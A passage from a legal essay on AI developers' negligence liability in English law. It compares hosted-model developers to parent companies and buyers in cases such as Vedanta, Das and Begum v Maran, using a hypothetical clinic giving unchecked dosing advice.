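The opportunity to control a deployer is easy to prove when the developer provides hosted access. Developers commonly require the deployer to follow a usage policy and reserve the right to monitor for breaches and close the account. These powers are narrower than a shareholder's, since a developer cannot replace the deployer's directors or rewrite its budget. They are stronger in one respect, because every answer comes from computers run by the developer or its host, and closing the account stops the answers. Loblaw could have cancelled its orders from New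 Wave, but New Wave could have kept sewing for other customers in the same building. A suspended deployer can also switch to another model, though it must connect its service to that model first.

Most claims would probably fail because the developer had not used its contractual control over the deployer. A developer may have thousands of deployers who accepted the same standard terms online, and its staff may never have looked at the service that caused the injury. Loblaw did more, since it paid for audits and received the results, but it still owed no duty.

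A developer has tested its model and seen how it fails across many customers, whereas Loblaw sold clothes and knew no more about buildings than its suppliers did. The developer could reply that it cannot foresee any particular mistake, since A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce listed the unpredictable link between a model's inputs and outputs among the special difficulties of AI cases. But a company can know that its model sometimes gets figures wrong without knowing when it will next do so, and *Chandler* required only that the parent knew, or ought to have known, that the system of work was unsafe.

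Reliance is harder, because the two leading cases disagree about whose reliance counts. In *Das* the judge looked for reliance by the victims. Almost every user of an AI service would fail that test, since few know whose model they are using or have read the developer's policies. In *Chandler*, Lady Justice Arden asked whether the subsidiary or its employees would rely on the parent. If the deployer's reliance is enough, a small business that cannot inspect the model's internals could plausibly argue that it relied on the developer.

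Developers will often draft the contract to prevent that argument. According to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), a developer is likely to exclude liability for a customer's particular deployment and to make the customer responsible for testing it. A patient never agreed to those terms, so they cannot take away her claim in negligence, but they are still evidence that the developer told the deployer not to rely on it. They may also entitle the developer to recover from the deployer whatever it pays the patient, although an indemnity from a small foreign company may be worth little.

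A company can owe a duty to strangers because of a contract alone. Doorey discusses *Fullowka v Pinkerton's*, a Supreme Court of Canada case about a security company hired to guard a mine during a strike. A striker planted a bomb that killed miners who had kept working. The court held that the relationship between the guards and the miners was close enough for a duty. Pinkerton's did not control the bomber, but it had significant control over the risk, and the miners had relied on its assurances that it would take reasonable care. The decision helps claimants argue that a company had control, but its emphasis on the miners' own reliance would weaken the claims of most users of an AI service.

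### What developers do with their powers

Whether a developer has used its opportunity depends on its dealings with a particular deployer. The first three routes in *Okpabi* help to classify those dealings. Selling hosted access on standard terms falls well short of route one, which requires the defendant to have managed or jointly managed the activity, because the deployer alone decides who may use the service, which questions it accepts and whether a person checks the answers.

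Joint engineering work could bring the developer within route one. Suppose a developer sends staff to a hospital group, where they write the model's instructions, choose what it may say about medicines and decide with the hospital when to launch. The developer has then made operational decisions about the service, as Dyson would have done if it had set the factory staff's working hours.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of examples so that it suits a task. Whether it points towards the developer's liability could depend on the developer's part in it. If a deployer uploads its own examples and the developer's computers do the rest automatically, the developer has managed nothing. If the developer's engineers choose the examples and test the result for a medicines service, the developer knows the intended use in detail and resembles the maker of a narrowly targeted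 application. Whittaker reports that the taskforce considers such a maker likely to be liable.

Safeguards built into the model fit route two, which covers a defective policy that others carry out as a matter of course. For example, a filter meant to stop the model from recommending doses might recognise drug names in English but miss those that Kenyan patients use. Every deployer would receive the same flawed filter at once. A mine manager who noticed an error in the group manual might depart from it, but a deployer could not change the filter.

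The developer could reasonably reply that a filter that catches nine bad answers in ten leaves patients safer than no filter, and that the deployer was free to add its own checks. The claimant would need more, such as evidence that the deployer dropped a clinician's review because the developer's documents described the filter as sufficient. A written usage rule could also be defective, as the workers alleged Dyson's policies were. For example, a developer might require a clinician's check while knowing that the customer employed no clinicians, and so have little reason to expect the rule to protect anyone.

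Under route three, the developer must have taken active steps to see that deployers followed its rules. Its staff would be doing roughly what the workers alleged Dyson's auditors did if they read a sample of a deployer's conversations, wrote to the deployer about breaches and checked that it had changed its instructions. Usually, though, software probably scans every customer's traffic and refers suspicious cases to a reviewer. A claimant could argue that this is closer supervision than any factory audit, because the software runs all the time and an auditor visits only once or twice a year.

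The developer's liability would depend heavily on what its software looks for. Bureau Veritas visited New Wave and reported on it, but its duty, if it had one, did not extend to the building's structure, which it had never agreed to inspect. By the same reasoning, a developer that scans only for fraud and weapons has not supervised advice on medicines. A developer that scans for unsafe medical advice, and finds some, is much more exposed to liability. A power to suspend accounts is weak evidence of supervision until the developer has used it, but a record of closing accounts for the same breach would show that the developer treated the hazard as its responsibility.

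### Updates and the bitcoin case

A developer's safety updates may also count against it. A&O Shearman reports the taskforce's view that a court may more readily find that a company assumed a duty of care if it has already sent out software changes to deal with a risk of harm. The taskforce applies this to the makers of applications and to other companies in the chain. Its view may interest judges because its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of England's most senior judges (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). He also sat on the 2024 Dyson appeal.

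The authority for this view is *Tulip Trading v van der Laan*, which the Court of Appeal decided in February 2023. Tulip Trading, a Seychelles company, claimed to own valuable bitcoin that it had lost in a hack, and it sued the developers who maintain the bitcoin software. It argued that they owed it fiduciary duties, which are duties of loyalty like those of a trustee, and that these required them to install a patch to protect its assets from the thieves (SCL, *Court of Appeal upholds appeal regarding fiduciary duties of developers*, 2023). The High Court had dismissed the claim as hopeless, but the Court of Appeal restored it. Whether the duty existed would depend on the facts found at trial (Wyatt and Whitehouse, *Court of Appeal finds that Bitcoin's developers may owe fiduciary duties*, 2023).

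The appeal judges were impressed by the developers' practical power over the software. The developers actively updated its code when someone found an error, and A&O Shearman identifies this "positive" control as the reason a duty was arguable. The developers answered that nobody is in charge of bitcoin. According to Morgan Lewis' *Software Developers and Fiduciary Duties to Cryptocurrency Owners* (2023), the court saw considerable force in the argument for a duty if decentralised governance "really is a myth", but it did not find that the developers owed one.

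The case supports the taskforce's view only modestly. The court decided that a duty was arguable, the duty concerned loyalty to property owners rather than care for people's safety, and the judge himself thought the facts were a long way from earlier cases. Control is clearer for a hosted model than for bitcoin, though, because nobody disputes that the developer can change the model and the deployer cannot. A developer that retrains its model to reduce wrong answers about medicines has also shown that it knows about the danger and can lessen it. Any duty should be limited to the risk that the updates addressed, in line with the Ontario court's approach to Loblaw's undertakings. The claim would be much weaker if the developer had released a corrected version and the deployer had chosen to stay on the old one.

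A&O Shearman worries that developers may hesitate to fix problems if fixing them creates a duty. Perell had the same fear about codes of conduct. The firm thinks other risks outweigh this effect, because a developer that stops updating will injure more people and, if a judge finds a duty on some other ground, will have a poor record to defend. Customers also pay for models that make fewer mistakes, so a developer has a commercial reason to keep improving them. The incentive to hold back may be stronger for monitoring, which costs money and produces a written record of what the developer knew.

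### A seller with thousands of customers

Dyson and Loblaw were buyers, whereas an AI developer is a seller. A buyer can insist on conditions because the factory wants its orders, and it profits when low wages or skipped repairs make the goods cheaper. A deployer pays the developer, may be able to choose among several rival developers, and runs a business that the developer may know nothing about. A company that sells accounting software, for example, is not expected to supervise its customers' accounts.

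The comparison is fair for software that the customer installs and runs. Hosted access, however, is a continuing service in which the developer's model produces the words that reach the patient. This supports a duty concerning the model's own behaviour, such as its tendency to invent doses, but not a duty to run the deployer's clinic, choose its staff or make sure that a nurse reads each message. Courts have already drawn similar limits, as when Dutch judges held Shell's parent company responsible for leak detection on one pipeline and nothing else.

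The number of potential claimants is a more serious difficulty. A developer might have thousands of deployers, each with thousands of users, and A&O Shearman points out that English courts are very reluctant to recognise a duty to an indeterminate class. Perell raised the same objection in *Das*, where the claimants had included everyone who was in the building. Doorey thinks that a claim by New Wave's employees alone would probably have avoided it. A claimant against a developer could similarly limit her class to people who used one identified service after the developer had learned that it was dangerous. Few deployers would be running such a service at any time. The developer would still have to find the serious complaints among many trivial ones, but that affects whether it acted reasonably, not whether it owed a duty.

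A buyer can send someone to look at a factory, whereas a developer sees only text and cannot tell from its records whether a clinician read a message before the patient did. But auditors see a factory only on the day they visit, when managers have had time to prepare, while a developer with full records can read what the service told people on any day. Some deployers will have negotiated terms under which the developer keeps no records of their traffic. The developer is then in much the same position as a buyer that never sent an auditor, and may learn of a problem only through a complaint.

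### The clinic example without shares

In the original clinic example, the English developer and the Kenyan company share no owners and are connected only by the contract for hosted access. The patient's case is stronger than the one in *Das* on two points. The developer's usage policy covers the exact hazard that injured her, advice on doses without a clinician's check, whereas Loblaw's code never mentioned the structure of buildings. Both complaints to the developer were about dosing, whereas the breaches Loblaw's auditors had reported were mostly about other matters. The complaints play the same role as Hall's letters in the claim against Dyson.

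Her difficulty is that the developer did so little. It wrote a rule and reserved powers to monitor and suspend, but on the facts so far it used neither power. The claimants against Dyson, by contrast, could point to training, audits and a team employed to enforce the rules. The developer would say that it could have intervened but did not, that the Kenyan company had agreed to test its own service, and that the patient had never heard of the developer. On those facts, the developer probably owes her no duty under routes one to three. As in the subsidiary variant, she would then have to rely on *Chandler* and the developer's knowledge of the danger.

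Disclosure might improve her position. The developer's records could show that its staff had already warned the Kenyan company about dosing, or that its engineers had helped set up the service. They could also show that it had updated the model to reduce dosing errors and knew that the fix did not work in Swahili. With any of these, she could argue that the developer had acted on the risk that injured her, which would bring her case closer to the one Dyson settled.

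The open-weights variant removes most of this control, since the developer has no traffic to review and no account to close, and may never have dealt with the Kenyan company at all. A licence that forbids unchecked dosing advice then resembles Loblaw's code, because the developer has little means of enforcing it. Route two might still be available if the fault lay in the published model or the developer's instructions, and the Kenyan company had used the model unchanged and followed the instructions. If the company had retrained the model, the developer could argue that it was no longer responsible for the fault, and the patient would need to compare the two versions to prove otherwise.

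## Public safety promises as a source of liability

The patient in the clinic example would struggle to establish a claim under the first three routes in *Okpabi* because the developer never acted on its rule about dosing advice. The fourth route, holding out, fits her case better because it can make a company liable for supervision it publicly claimed to exercise but did not.

### Paragraphs 53 and 61 of *Vedanta*

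The idea that public promises may create liability comes from paragraph 53 of Lord Briggs's judgment. He first described a parent that actively enforces its policies, which is now route three. He then said that a parent might incur the same responsibility if it claimed in published materials to exercise that degree of supervision and control, "even if it does not in fact do so". Its failure to supervise might then amount to "the abdication of a responsibility which it has publicly undertaken".

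Suppose a mining company tells investors that its engineers inspect each of its subsidiaries' dams every year, but they have never visited one, and a dam bursts. If the villagers downstream claimed that the company had supervised the dam badly, it could answer that it had never supervised the dam. If they instead claimed that the company had held itself out as supervising the dam, that answer would be an admission, because the breach is the failure to inspect.

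At paragraph 61, Lord Briggs put Vedanta's own publications to a different use, treating them as evidence that the supervision had really happened. He found them "sufficient on their own" to make the case arguable. A claimant can therefore use a company's public statements as evidence that it supervised as described or, if it did not, as a possible basis for a duty.

The second use has less authority behind it. The case summary *Lungowe v Vedanta* classes Lord Briggs's examples of how a duty may arise, including holding out, as obiter, meaning that they were not necessary to the decision and do not bind later judges. At paragraph 148 of *Okpabi*, Lord Hamblen cited holding out as an example of a duty that may arise regardless of control, but he did not decide whether Shell had done it. In *Rihan v Ernst & Young*, another English case, the judge read *Vedanta* as concerning parents that had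 undertaken a supervisory role. If that means a role the parent actually performed, it is hard to reconcile with Lord Briggs's words "even if it does not in fact do so". Those words would have no effect if a company could always escape liability by proving that it had not supervised.

Bradshaw (2020), in *Corporate Liability for Toxic Torts Abroad*, finds it difficult to see how a parent can have volunteered for responsibility when the whole purpose of a corporate group is to limit liability. Her objection is strongest when a judge infers responsibility from how a group works, and weaker when the parent has publicly held itself out as responsible, because publishing a statement is voluntary even if the group was structured to limit liability.

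### Aspirations, rules and claims to enforce

Whether a public safety promise creates a duty depends largely on its wording. An aspiration, such as the goal in Shell's 2014 sustainability report of achieving "no harm and no leaks from its operations", is a poor basis for a duty because it does not identify any particular task that the company took on. In the same report, Shell wrote that it was continuing to invest in the reliability and maintenance of its facilities to reduce spills. A judge could check that claim about current practice against maintenance budgets.

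Companies also publish rules for how their subsidiaries, suppliers or customers should behave. African Business' *Zambian mining judgment calls for greater scrutiny of multinationals* (2019) describes such group-wide policies as very common and not enough by themselves to make a parent responsible to local communities. Vedanta's environmental standards were "mandatory across the Group", but many parent companies could write the same about theirs.

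Vedanta publicly claimed to enforce its rules. Its 2012–13 report, *Embedding Sustainability*, said it had a governance framework to ensure that its operations did not contaminate surface or ground water, and stressed that its own board oversaw the subsidiaries. Bradshaw concludes that Vedanta was "on the hook" because it reported that it had implemented its policy, including through a certified environmental management system, and not merely because it published reports. The same distinction matters when drafting a safety page. "Our customers must have a doctor check this advice" states a rule, while "we make sure that a doctor checks this advice" makes a claim that somebody can later test against the company's records.

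A judge would probably give less weight to a company's statement that it plans to start inspections next year than to a statement that it already carries them out, because a company with only a plan has not yet taken on the job of inspecting.

### What AI developers publish

Paragraph 53 is about a parent and its subsidiaries, so a claim against a developer would need to extend it to customers. Bradshaw thinks that *Vedanta* could reach contractual relationships in supply chains, because the shareholding seems to make no significant difference. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Implication of UK Supreme Court decision in Vedanta v Lungowe* also identifies consequences beyond corporate groups. Holding out may extend to customers more easily than the other routes do, because the duty arises from what the company claimed about its own supervision, and a company can make that claim about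 a customer as readily as about a subsidiary.

A developer's usage policy mostly sets rules for others. If it forbids unsupervised medical advice, an injured user can cite it to show that the developer foresaw the danger, but the developer has not claimed to monitor anyone. Many policies or terms of service add that the developer may monitor use and suspend accounts, without saying that it does. A sentence such as "we monitor all traffic for breaches of this policy" would be a claim to enforce and, unless the developer limited it, would cover every prohibition in the policy.

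A safety framework typically sets out which dangerous abilities the developer will test a new model for and which safeguards it will apply before release. A claimant who had already established a duty could use these commitments to argue that the developer breached it by falling below its own standard. They would be less useful for establishing the duty, because they concern the developer's own conduct, and a promise to test a model before release does not commit the developer to supervising the businesses that later use it.

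Reports on banned accounts are better evidence of supervision because they describe enforcement the developer has already carried out. Their usefulness depends on their subject, however, and a report about fraud does little to support the claim of a patient injured by a wrong dose. The developer could also argue that listing the accounts it caught does not amount to promising to catch the rest.

The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, is suing OpenAI in California and alleges that its chatbot encouraged him. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, quotes the answer OpenAI filed in November 2025. In it, OpenAI stated that it had thoroughly tested its GPT-4o model, including for users' mental health, and that the model had passed, as shown by "the safety scorecard OpenAI publicly releases". It added that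 it had built guardrails into its models and updated them in light of testing. Someone injured through another company's product could use these factual claims to show that OpenAI knew of the risk to mental health and had taken on the task of testing for it. But the claims concern OpenAI's work on its own model, so they would not show that it supervised the other company.

The other statement is a warning. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its newest models had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. After that, it could hardly argue that hacking with the model was unforeseeable. The announcement is evidence that Anthropic knew of the risk, but it doesn't promise to supervise the model's users, so a claimant would need another source for that promise.

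### Victims who never read the promise

If holding out created liability only to people who had relied on the developer's statement, it would help almost no one injured by an AI service. English lawyers disagree about whether an assumption of responsibility requires the victim to have known of the undertaking and relied on it, and many think it does. The legal scholar Donal Nolan argues that reliance is not required, using the example of a doctor who begins to treat an unconscious patient. The patient does not rely on the doctor, but the doctor owes a duty because the doctor has started the treatment.

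*Vedanta* supports Nolan's position. The villagers in Zambia were subsistence farmers who had no reason to know what a London company put in its sustainability reports, and Lord Briggs did not ask whether they had read them. In the Rana Plaza case, by contrast, the Ontario judge counted it against the workers that they did not know about Loblaw's standards.

Nolan's example does not fully answer the difficulty, because the doctor has begun treatment, whereas a company that only publishes a false claim to supervise has begun nothing. A stranger who never saw the claim is no worse off than if the company had stayed silent. A claimant can deal with this by showing that somebody else relied on the claim. For example, a clinic might have dropped its own checks, or a health ministry might have approved the service, because it believed that the developer was filtering dangerous answers. The patient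 would then have lost a protection because of the promise, even though she never heard of it. If nobody relied on it, she would be asking the court to enforce a public promise for its own sake. Paragraph 53 seems to allow that, but a trial judge might hesitate.

### Does the rule reward silence?

A company that can incur a duty by describing its supervision has a reason to describe less of it. It may also have a reason to supervise less, since actual supervision leads to a duty under the third route. The day after the *Vedanta* judgment, Robert McCorquodale, who had represented two campaigning organisations in the case, warned in *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care* that some companies might stop seeking to set human rights and environmental standards across their groups. Bradshaw predicted that companies would retreat from publicly describing robust management systems. Herrington Carmichael's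 *The Parent Trap* advises companies to be careful how they portray their oversight of subsidiaries and partners, although the firm also tells them to monitor their operations actively.

Ramakrishnan makes a related argument about frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Most of his article defends negligence as the main basis for suing them, but he notes that a company that investigates the dangers of its product compiles evidence that the product can cause harm and that the company knew it. In American courts, that knowledge can lead to punitive damages, which punish the defendant, on top of compensation. A self-interested company may therefore prefer not to test, not to study a worrying result too closely, or not to publish it. Fear of bad publicity has the same effect, and the prospect of lawsuits strengthens it.

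This is true of any dangerous product, but Ramakrishnan thinks it matters more for AI. Regulators push car and chemical makers to test and disclose, and he sees no comparable regime for AI development, although California and New York have begun to require safety protocols. AI companies also have much of the expertise, so society depends on them to discover dangers that outsiders do not yet understand.

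Ramakrishnan finds a similar incentive in the choice between hosted access and open weights. If a criminal uses a hosted model for a cyberattack, the developer's logs may prove it. If the criminal has downloaded the model, the victims may never be able to prove which model was used, so the riskier release makes the developer harder to sue. The *Vedanta* reasoning creates the same incentive, because a developer that cannot see how people use its model cannot advertise that it supervises them. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law provides a counterweight, since a court may find the developer careless for choosing the riskier release without adequate reason.

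Part of his argument is weaker in England, where judges rarely award punitive damages and decide negligence claims without a jury. More generally, ignorance may itself be negligent. *Chandler* covers what a parent ought to have known, and Ramakrishnan cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision, *Lance v Wyeth*, under which a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it should have known was too harmful for anyone. Keeping no records may not help a developer either. A&O Shearman reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that a judge could draw inferences, or view the claimant's evidence more favourably, where the defendant's failure to keep information helped create the uncertainty.

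That reply assumes that the developer owes a duty. Unilever owed none, partly because it had left crisis planning to its Kenyan subsidiary, and knowing less does not hurt a company in that position in court. A developer cannot plausibly claim ignorance of how its own model behaves, but its legal position may be stronger if it never learns what a particular customer does with the model.

Outside pressure also makes it hard for companies to stay silent. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, observes that stakeholders and mandatory reporting rules oblige companies to show that they have carried out their environmental and social strategies. The firm adds that this requires more oversight from the top, which may expose the parent to liability. McCorquodale points out that large listed companies in Britain must already report on environmental, social and human rights matters. AI developers also face commercial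 pressure, since a hospital choosing between two models is likely to ask how each developer deals with dangerous answers.

A company that supervises less will probably also cause more harm, and so face more claims. A&O Shearman made this point about safety updates. *How Companies Should Respond to the Vedanta Ruling*, by the sustainability consultancy BSR, applies it to group policies and argues that the best defence is to run them well enough that nobody has cause to sue. Companies also need evidence of careful work to defend themselves against claims. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had answered a claim about a model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Each time, the developer maintained that it had taken reasonable precautions, which a developer that had stopped testing could not do.

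These are better reasons for supervising customers than for publishing. A developer could monitor its customers carefully, keep full records in case it needed them in court, and tell the public nothing. Injured people would then lack the kind of evidence that the villagers in Vedanta used to reach disclosure. Bradshaw expects that without public information about how a parent and its subsidiary work together, claimants may struggle to show an arguable case.

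A company that publishes safety promises takes the risk that others will later compare them with its internal files. In July 2026, a coalition including Amnesty International used internal Shell emails, audits and reviews from the English proceedings to challenge the company's public account of its Nigerian operations, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Nigeria* (2026). Directors of other companies could respond by making their public statements more accurate or by making fewer of them.

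Ramakrishnan concludes that judges cannot solve this problem by adjusting liability rules. He suggests that legislators consider extra damages against developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm or to hire independent auditors, and he ultimately wants regulators to make sure developers look for risks. Bradshaw similarly prefers statutory duties enforced by a public agency. If the law requires a company to supervise and report, the company can no longer avoid a duty by choosing not to do so.

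### Company behaviour since 2019

There is little evidence that *Vedanta* made companies withdraw public commitments. KPMG reported in 2022 that 96% of the world's 250 largest companies published sustainability reports, compared with 95% in 2011, so large companies did not stop reporting after the judgment. But the figure measures only whether companies published a report, and they could have replaced every claim to enforce their policies with an aspiration without changing it. Many of the 250 also have little reason to expect a lawsuit in an English court.

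In 2021 Shell's *Control framework* applied its mandatory safety and environmental rules to Shell entities and the ventures they operated, including contractor staff. Under the 2022 version, the Shell company that hired contract staff decided whether particular rules applied to them based on the risks of the work, and contractors could follow industry standards instead of Shell's. The change came soon after *Okpabi*, and it is the sort of narrowing that critics of *Vedanta* had feared. But Shell gave no reason for it, and it concerned contractors, whereas *Okpabi* concerned a subsidiary. It could just as easily have been a practical decision about purchasing.

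Shell's *Commitments, policies and standards* still sets out a framework that applies to all its companies. On its page about the Nigerian claims, Shell states that the parent set group standards and carried out oversight, audits and assurance, and that any intervention was limited and exceptional. Shell is trying to separate oversight from operational control. This distinction may help against an allegation that it ran the pipelines, but oversight and audits are close to the supervision that Lord Briggs described in paragraph 53.

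Liability has changed corporate behaviour in other ways. After asbestos lawsuits, the manufacturer Manville moved its other businesses into separate companies so that the claims could not spread to them. At least one company has probably reworded a sustainability report for similar reasons, but such edits are hard to detect from outside. To measure them, a researcher would have to compare many companies' reports from before and after 2019.

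### The policy on dosing advice

In the clinic example, the developer's policy on dosing advice sets a rule for the Kenyan company, and the developer reserves a power in its terms of service. Neither document amounts to the developer holding itself out as a supervisor. On these documents alone, the patient could show that the developer foresaw the danger but not that it claimed to supervise anyone.

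Her case would be stronger if the developer had also published a page saying that it reviews health services built on its model to confirm that clinicians check the doses. She could then argue that it had publicly undertaken the task that would have protected her, and had abdicated it by ignoring two complaints for six weeks. If the page said only that the developer monitors for breaches of its usage policy, she could argue that the dosing rule was part of that policy. The developer might answer that any reader would take this to mean automated scanning for the worst abuses. Its records would show what the scanning covered, and whether the Kenyan company or its clinics had relied on the page when deciding how much checking to do themselves.

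She would also have to prove that the promised review would have prevented her injury. A reviewer who read a sample of the messages might have noticed that no clinician was involved and suspended the service before the wrong dose went out. If the developer had promised only annual reviews of each service and the next was months away, the lack of a review might not have caused her injury, and she would have to rely on how the developer handled the complaints.

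In the subsidiary variant, paragraph 53 would apply almost as written, since the developer would be a parent describing its supervision of a company it owned. In the open-weights variant, a general statement that the developer monitors misuse would be untrue of the Kenyan company, because the developer cannot see what happens on the company's computers. Paragraph 53 does not excuse an untrue statement, but she would probably fail on causation, because no review by the developer could have found or stopped the wrong dose. She might still succeed if the developer had publicly promised to warn the model's known users about reported dangers, and had received the two complaints but warned nobody.

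## Supplying something dangerous that others misuse

Under the arguments discussed so far, the patient in the clinic example needs evidence that the developer managed or supervised the Kenyan company's service, or told the public that it did. She could instead argue that the developer is liable because it supplied the model. In English law, someone who creates a danger may owe a duty to people whom a third party then injures with it, even without supervising that third party. The closest decided case is about an oil tanker that an English company sold for scrap.

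### Exceptions to the rule on third parties

Judges usually take the exceptions from Lord Goff's speech in *Smith v Littlewoods*, a 1987 decision of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Littlewoods owned a disused cinema. Vandals started a fire there that damaged the buildings next door, and the neighbours sued Littlewoods and lost. Lord Goff thought that a defendant might be liable for a third party's wrong if:

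- it had a special relationship with the victim, for example because it had assumed responsibility for the victim's safety;
- it had a special relationship with the wrongdoer that required it to control them;
- it had negligently created a source of danger that other people could foreseeably interfere with; or
- it knew, or could have found out, that others were creating a danger on its property, and took no reasonable steps against it.

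The parent-company claims rely mainly on assumption of responsibility, whereas the duty over a source of danger comes from something the defendant did earlier. Lord Goff's example was *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), in which a driver left a horse-drawn van unattended in a busy street. A boy threw a stone, the horses bolted, and they injured a policeman who tried to stop them. The van's owners were liable. Littlewoods' empty cinema was not an obvious danger in the same way, and nobody had told the company about earlier fires there.

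The result could have been different if the owner had known that intruders kept lighting fires. Lord Goff thought an owner who knows this may have to keep them out, tell the police or warn the neighbours, and a large company might even have to pay for someone to watch the building. Mrs Justice May quoted this passage in the High Court's 2025 ruling in *Alame & ors. v Shell plc*, which was about stolen oil in Nigeria.

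### The sale of the *Maran Centaurus*

By the summer of 2017 the tanker *Maran Centaurus* had reached the end of its working life. A Liberian company in the Angelicoussis shipping group owned it, and Maran (UK) Ltd, an English company in the same group, acted as broker for its sale. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Hamida Begum (on behalf of MD Khalil Mollah) v Maran (UK) Ltd* (2021), Maran agreed a sale to Hsejar Maritime, a "cash buyer", which is a trader that buys old ships and takes on the risk that the breaking yard will not pay. The price was over $16 million, or $404 a ton, near the top of the likely range. Hsejar took the ship in Singapore with only a modest amount of fuel.

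Hsejar took delivery on 5 September, and by the end of the month the ship was beached at Chattogram, Bangladesh. In the yards there, crews drive ships onto tidal mud and labourers take them apart by hand from the top down, without cranes, scaffolding or harnesses. On 30 March 2018 Mohammed Khalil Mollah, who had worked in the yards for about nine years, fell to his death from the upper part of the ship.

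His widow, Hamida Begum, sued Maran. She alleged that it had complete control over who bought the ship and for how much, and must have known where the ship would end up. Unsafe yards pay more, so the high price pointed to Bangladesh, as did the small amount of fuel on board. Her expert testified that only China could have broken up so large a tanker safely. Shipowners seldom chose that option, because of the cost. Chinese and Turkish yards together took only 80,000 of the 11 million tonnes of tankers broken up in 2018. *Shipbreaking judgment* (Holland and Bonner, 2021), written by Begum's solicitors, cites an estimate by Norway's Council on Ethics that an owner makes $3 million to $7 million more per ship by choosing a beach.

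Maran asked the High Court to dismiss the claim without a trial. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the company argued that nothing it did had caused the accident, that it had no control over the yard or its workers, and that it had assumed no responsibility for them. Mr Justice Jay refused in July 2020. Serle Court's *Begum v Maran (UK) Ltd* treats as crucial his view that arranging the sale, given what Maran knew, was a positive act and not merely a failure to protect the workers. The distinction matters because English law seldom requires people to protect strangers but does expect them not to put strangers in danger.

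### What the appeal judges accepted

Maran appealed and lost in March 2021. Its best argument was that it had sold the ship to an intermediary, which was free to choose the yard, under a contract that required safe demolition. The Court of Appeal did not think this made the claim hopeless. The price and the amount of fuel on board made sense only if the ship was going to Bangladesh, so Maran arguably had as much control over its destination as if it had sold directly to the yard. The buyer had promised to use a yard with good health and safety practices, but both sides knew that people in the trade ignored such clauses. Begum offered evidence that Maran could have insisted on a properly equipped yard.

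Maran also argued that Mollah might just as easily have died working on another ship. The judges were not persuaded, and thought it arguable that a different decision by Maran would have made a real difference.

Lord Justice Males explained most clearly why the case was unusual. Most sellers know only that a buyer might be careless, but in his view the breaker's failure to take care of its workers "was a certainty, as the defendant knew". Maran could not change working conditions at the yard, but it could decide whether Mollah would face them on its ship. Males thought this was arguably enough to create a close relationship between Maran and Mollah.

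The judges had doubts, however. Lord Justice Coulson, who gave the main judgment, called the basis of the claim unusual and placed the alleged duty at the very edge of the law's development. Jay had concluded that the facts did not fit easily into any recognised category. He was also unimpressed by Begum's alternative argument, based on the ordinary principle in *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 case that made manufacturers responsible to the eventual users of their products, but he let it go forward. Heppinstall (2021), in *Court of Appeal refuses to strike out novel foreign ship breaking yard*, notes that neither court thought the claim would be easy to establish.

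The claim went back to the High Court on a narrow question about time limits, and Heppinstall thought it might well have been brought too late. No published judgment appears to have decided whether Maran owed Mollah a duty, and in 2026 A&O Shearman still cited the case only as one where a duty was arguable. Lawyers have nonetheless used it outside shipping, in the High Court hearing of the bitcoin case *Tulip Trading*, in an argument about extending the duty of care to harm by third parties.

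### Calling the police in Sierra Leone

A year before *Begum*, the Court of Appeal rejected a comparable argument in *Kalma v African Minerals*, where Coulson also gave the main judgment. African Minerals ran an iron ore mine in Sierra Leone. During unrest around the mine in 2010 and 2012, the company called on the police and supplied them with money, vehicles and accommodation. Officers beat, shot and wrongly detained local people, and one person died. The victims sued the company in England, and their case, unlike Begum's, reached trial.

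The claimants argued, among other things, that the company had created the danger by equipping a force it knew to be prone to violence. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal disagreed. In their view, the claimants were complaining that the company had failed to protect them from the police, which ordinary negligence law does not usually require. The company had asked the police to do their lawful job of keeping order. The claimants also failed to prove that the company and the police shared a plan to use unlawful force, because foreseeing that the police might use it did not amount to intending it.

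The company in *Kalma* was more obviously connected to the wrongdoers than Maran was, since it gave them supplies and they were protecting its mine. But police can respond to a call without hurting anyone, whereas on the assumed facts in *Begum* a yard at Chattogram could not break up a tanker safely. Maran also had a safer buyer available and, the widow said, chose the less safe one because it paid more. The procedural stage matters too, because the judge in *Kalma* had heard the evidence, while the judges in *Begum* assumed that the widow could prove the facts she alleged.

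Most sales of an AI model look more like *Kalma*. The deployer has a lawful business, most of its users come to no harm, and the developer gains nothing from the deployer's carelessness. A sale would start to resemble *Begum* if the developer knew that a particular customer would use the model in a way that was bound to injure people. For example, a company might tell the developer's sales staff that it plans to replace the only nurse on an emergency line with the model, after the developer's tests have shown that the model misses strokes.

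### Knives and general-purpose models

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considered sources of danger in its July 2026 statement and, according to A&O Shearman, thought it "not impossible" that a developer could be responsible for releasing a model without suitable safeguards if the developer knew people could misuse it to cause certain kinds of harm. The taskforce expected such cases to be rare, and thought that the more general the model's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be. A developer may know that some customers will misuse its model, just as a knife manufacturer knows that some buyers will stab people, but nobody holds the manufacturer responsible for the stabbings.

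Foreseeable use is treated differently from misuse. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports the taskforce's view that the developer of a foundation model may owe a duty where someone foreseeably suffers harm from a foreseeable use of it. Mandagere connects this view with the claim by Adam Raine's family against OpenAI. Talking to a chatbot about distress is an ordinary use, so the family does not need to show that anyone misused it. OpenAI responds that the chatbot told Raine more than a hundred times to contact crisis services, which is an argument about whether the company took reasonable care.

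Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's general conclusion that liability for misuse by a "bad actor" is unlikely unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or the developer or deployer had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* treats this as a question of causation. A wrongdoer's independent decision may break the chain between the developer's carelessness and the injury, so a developer could escape liability even if it had breached its duty.

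### How far the comparison with knives goes

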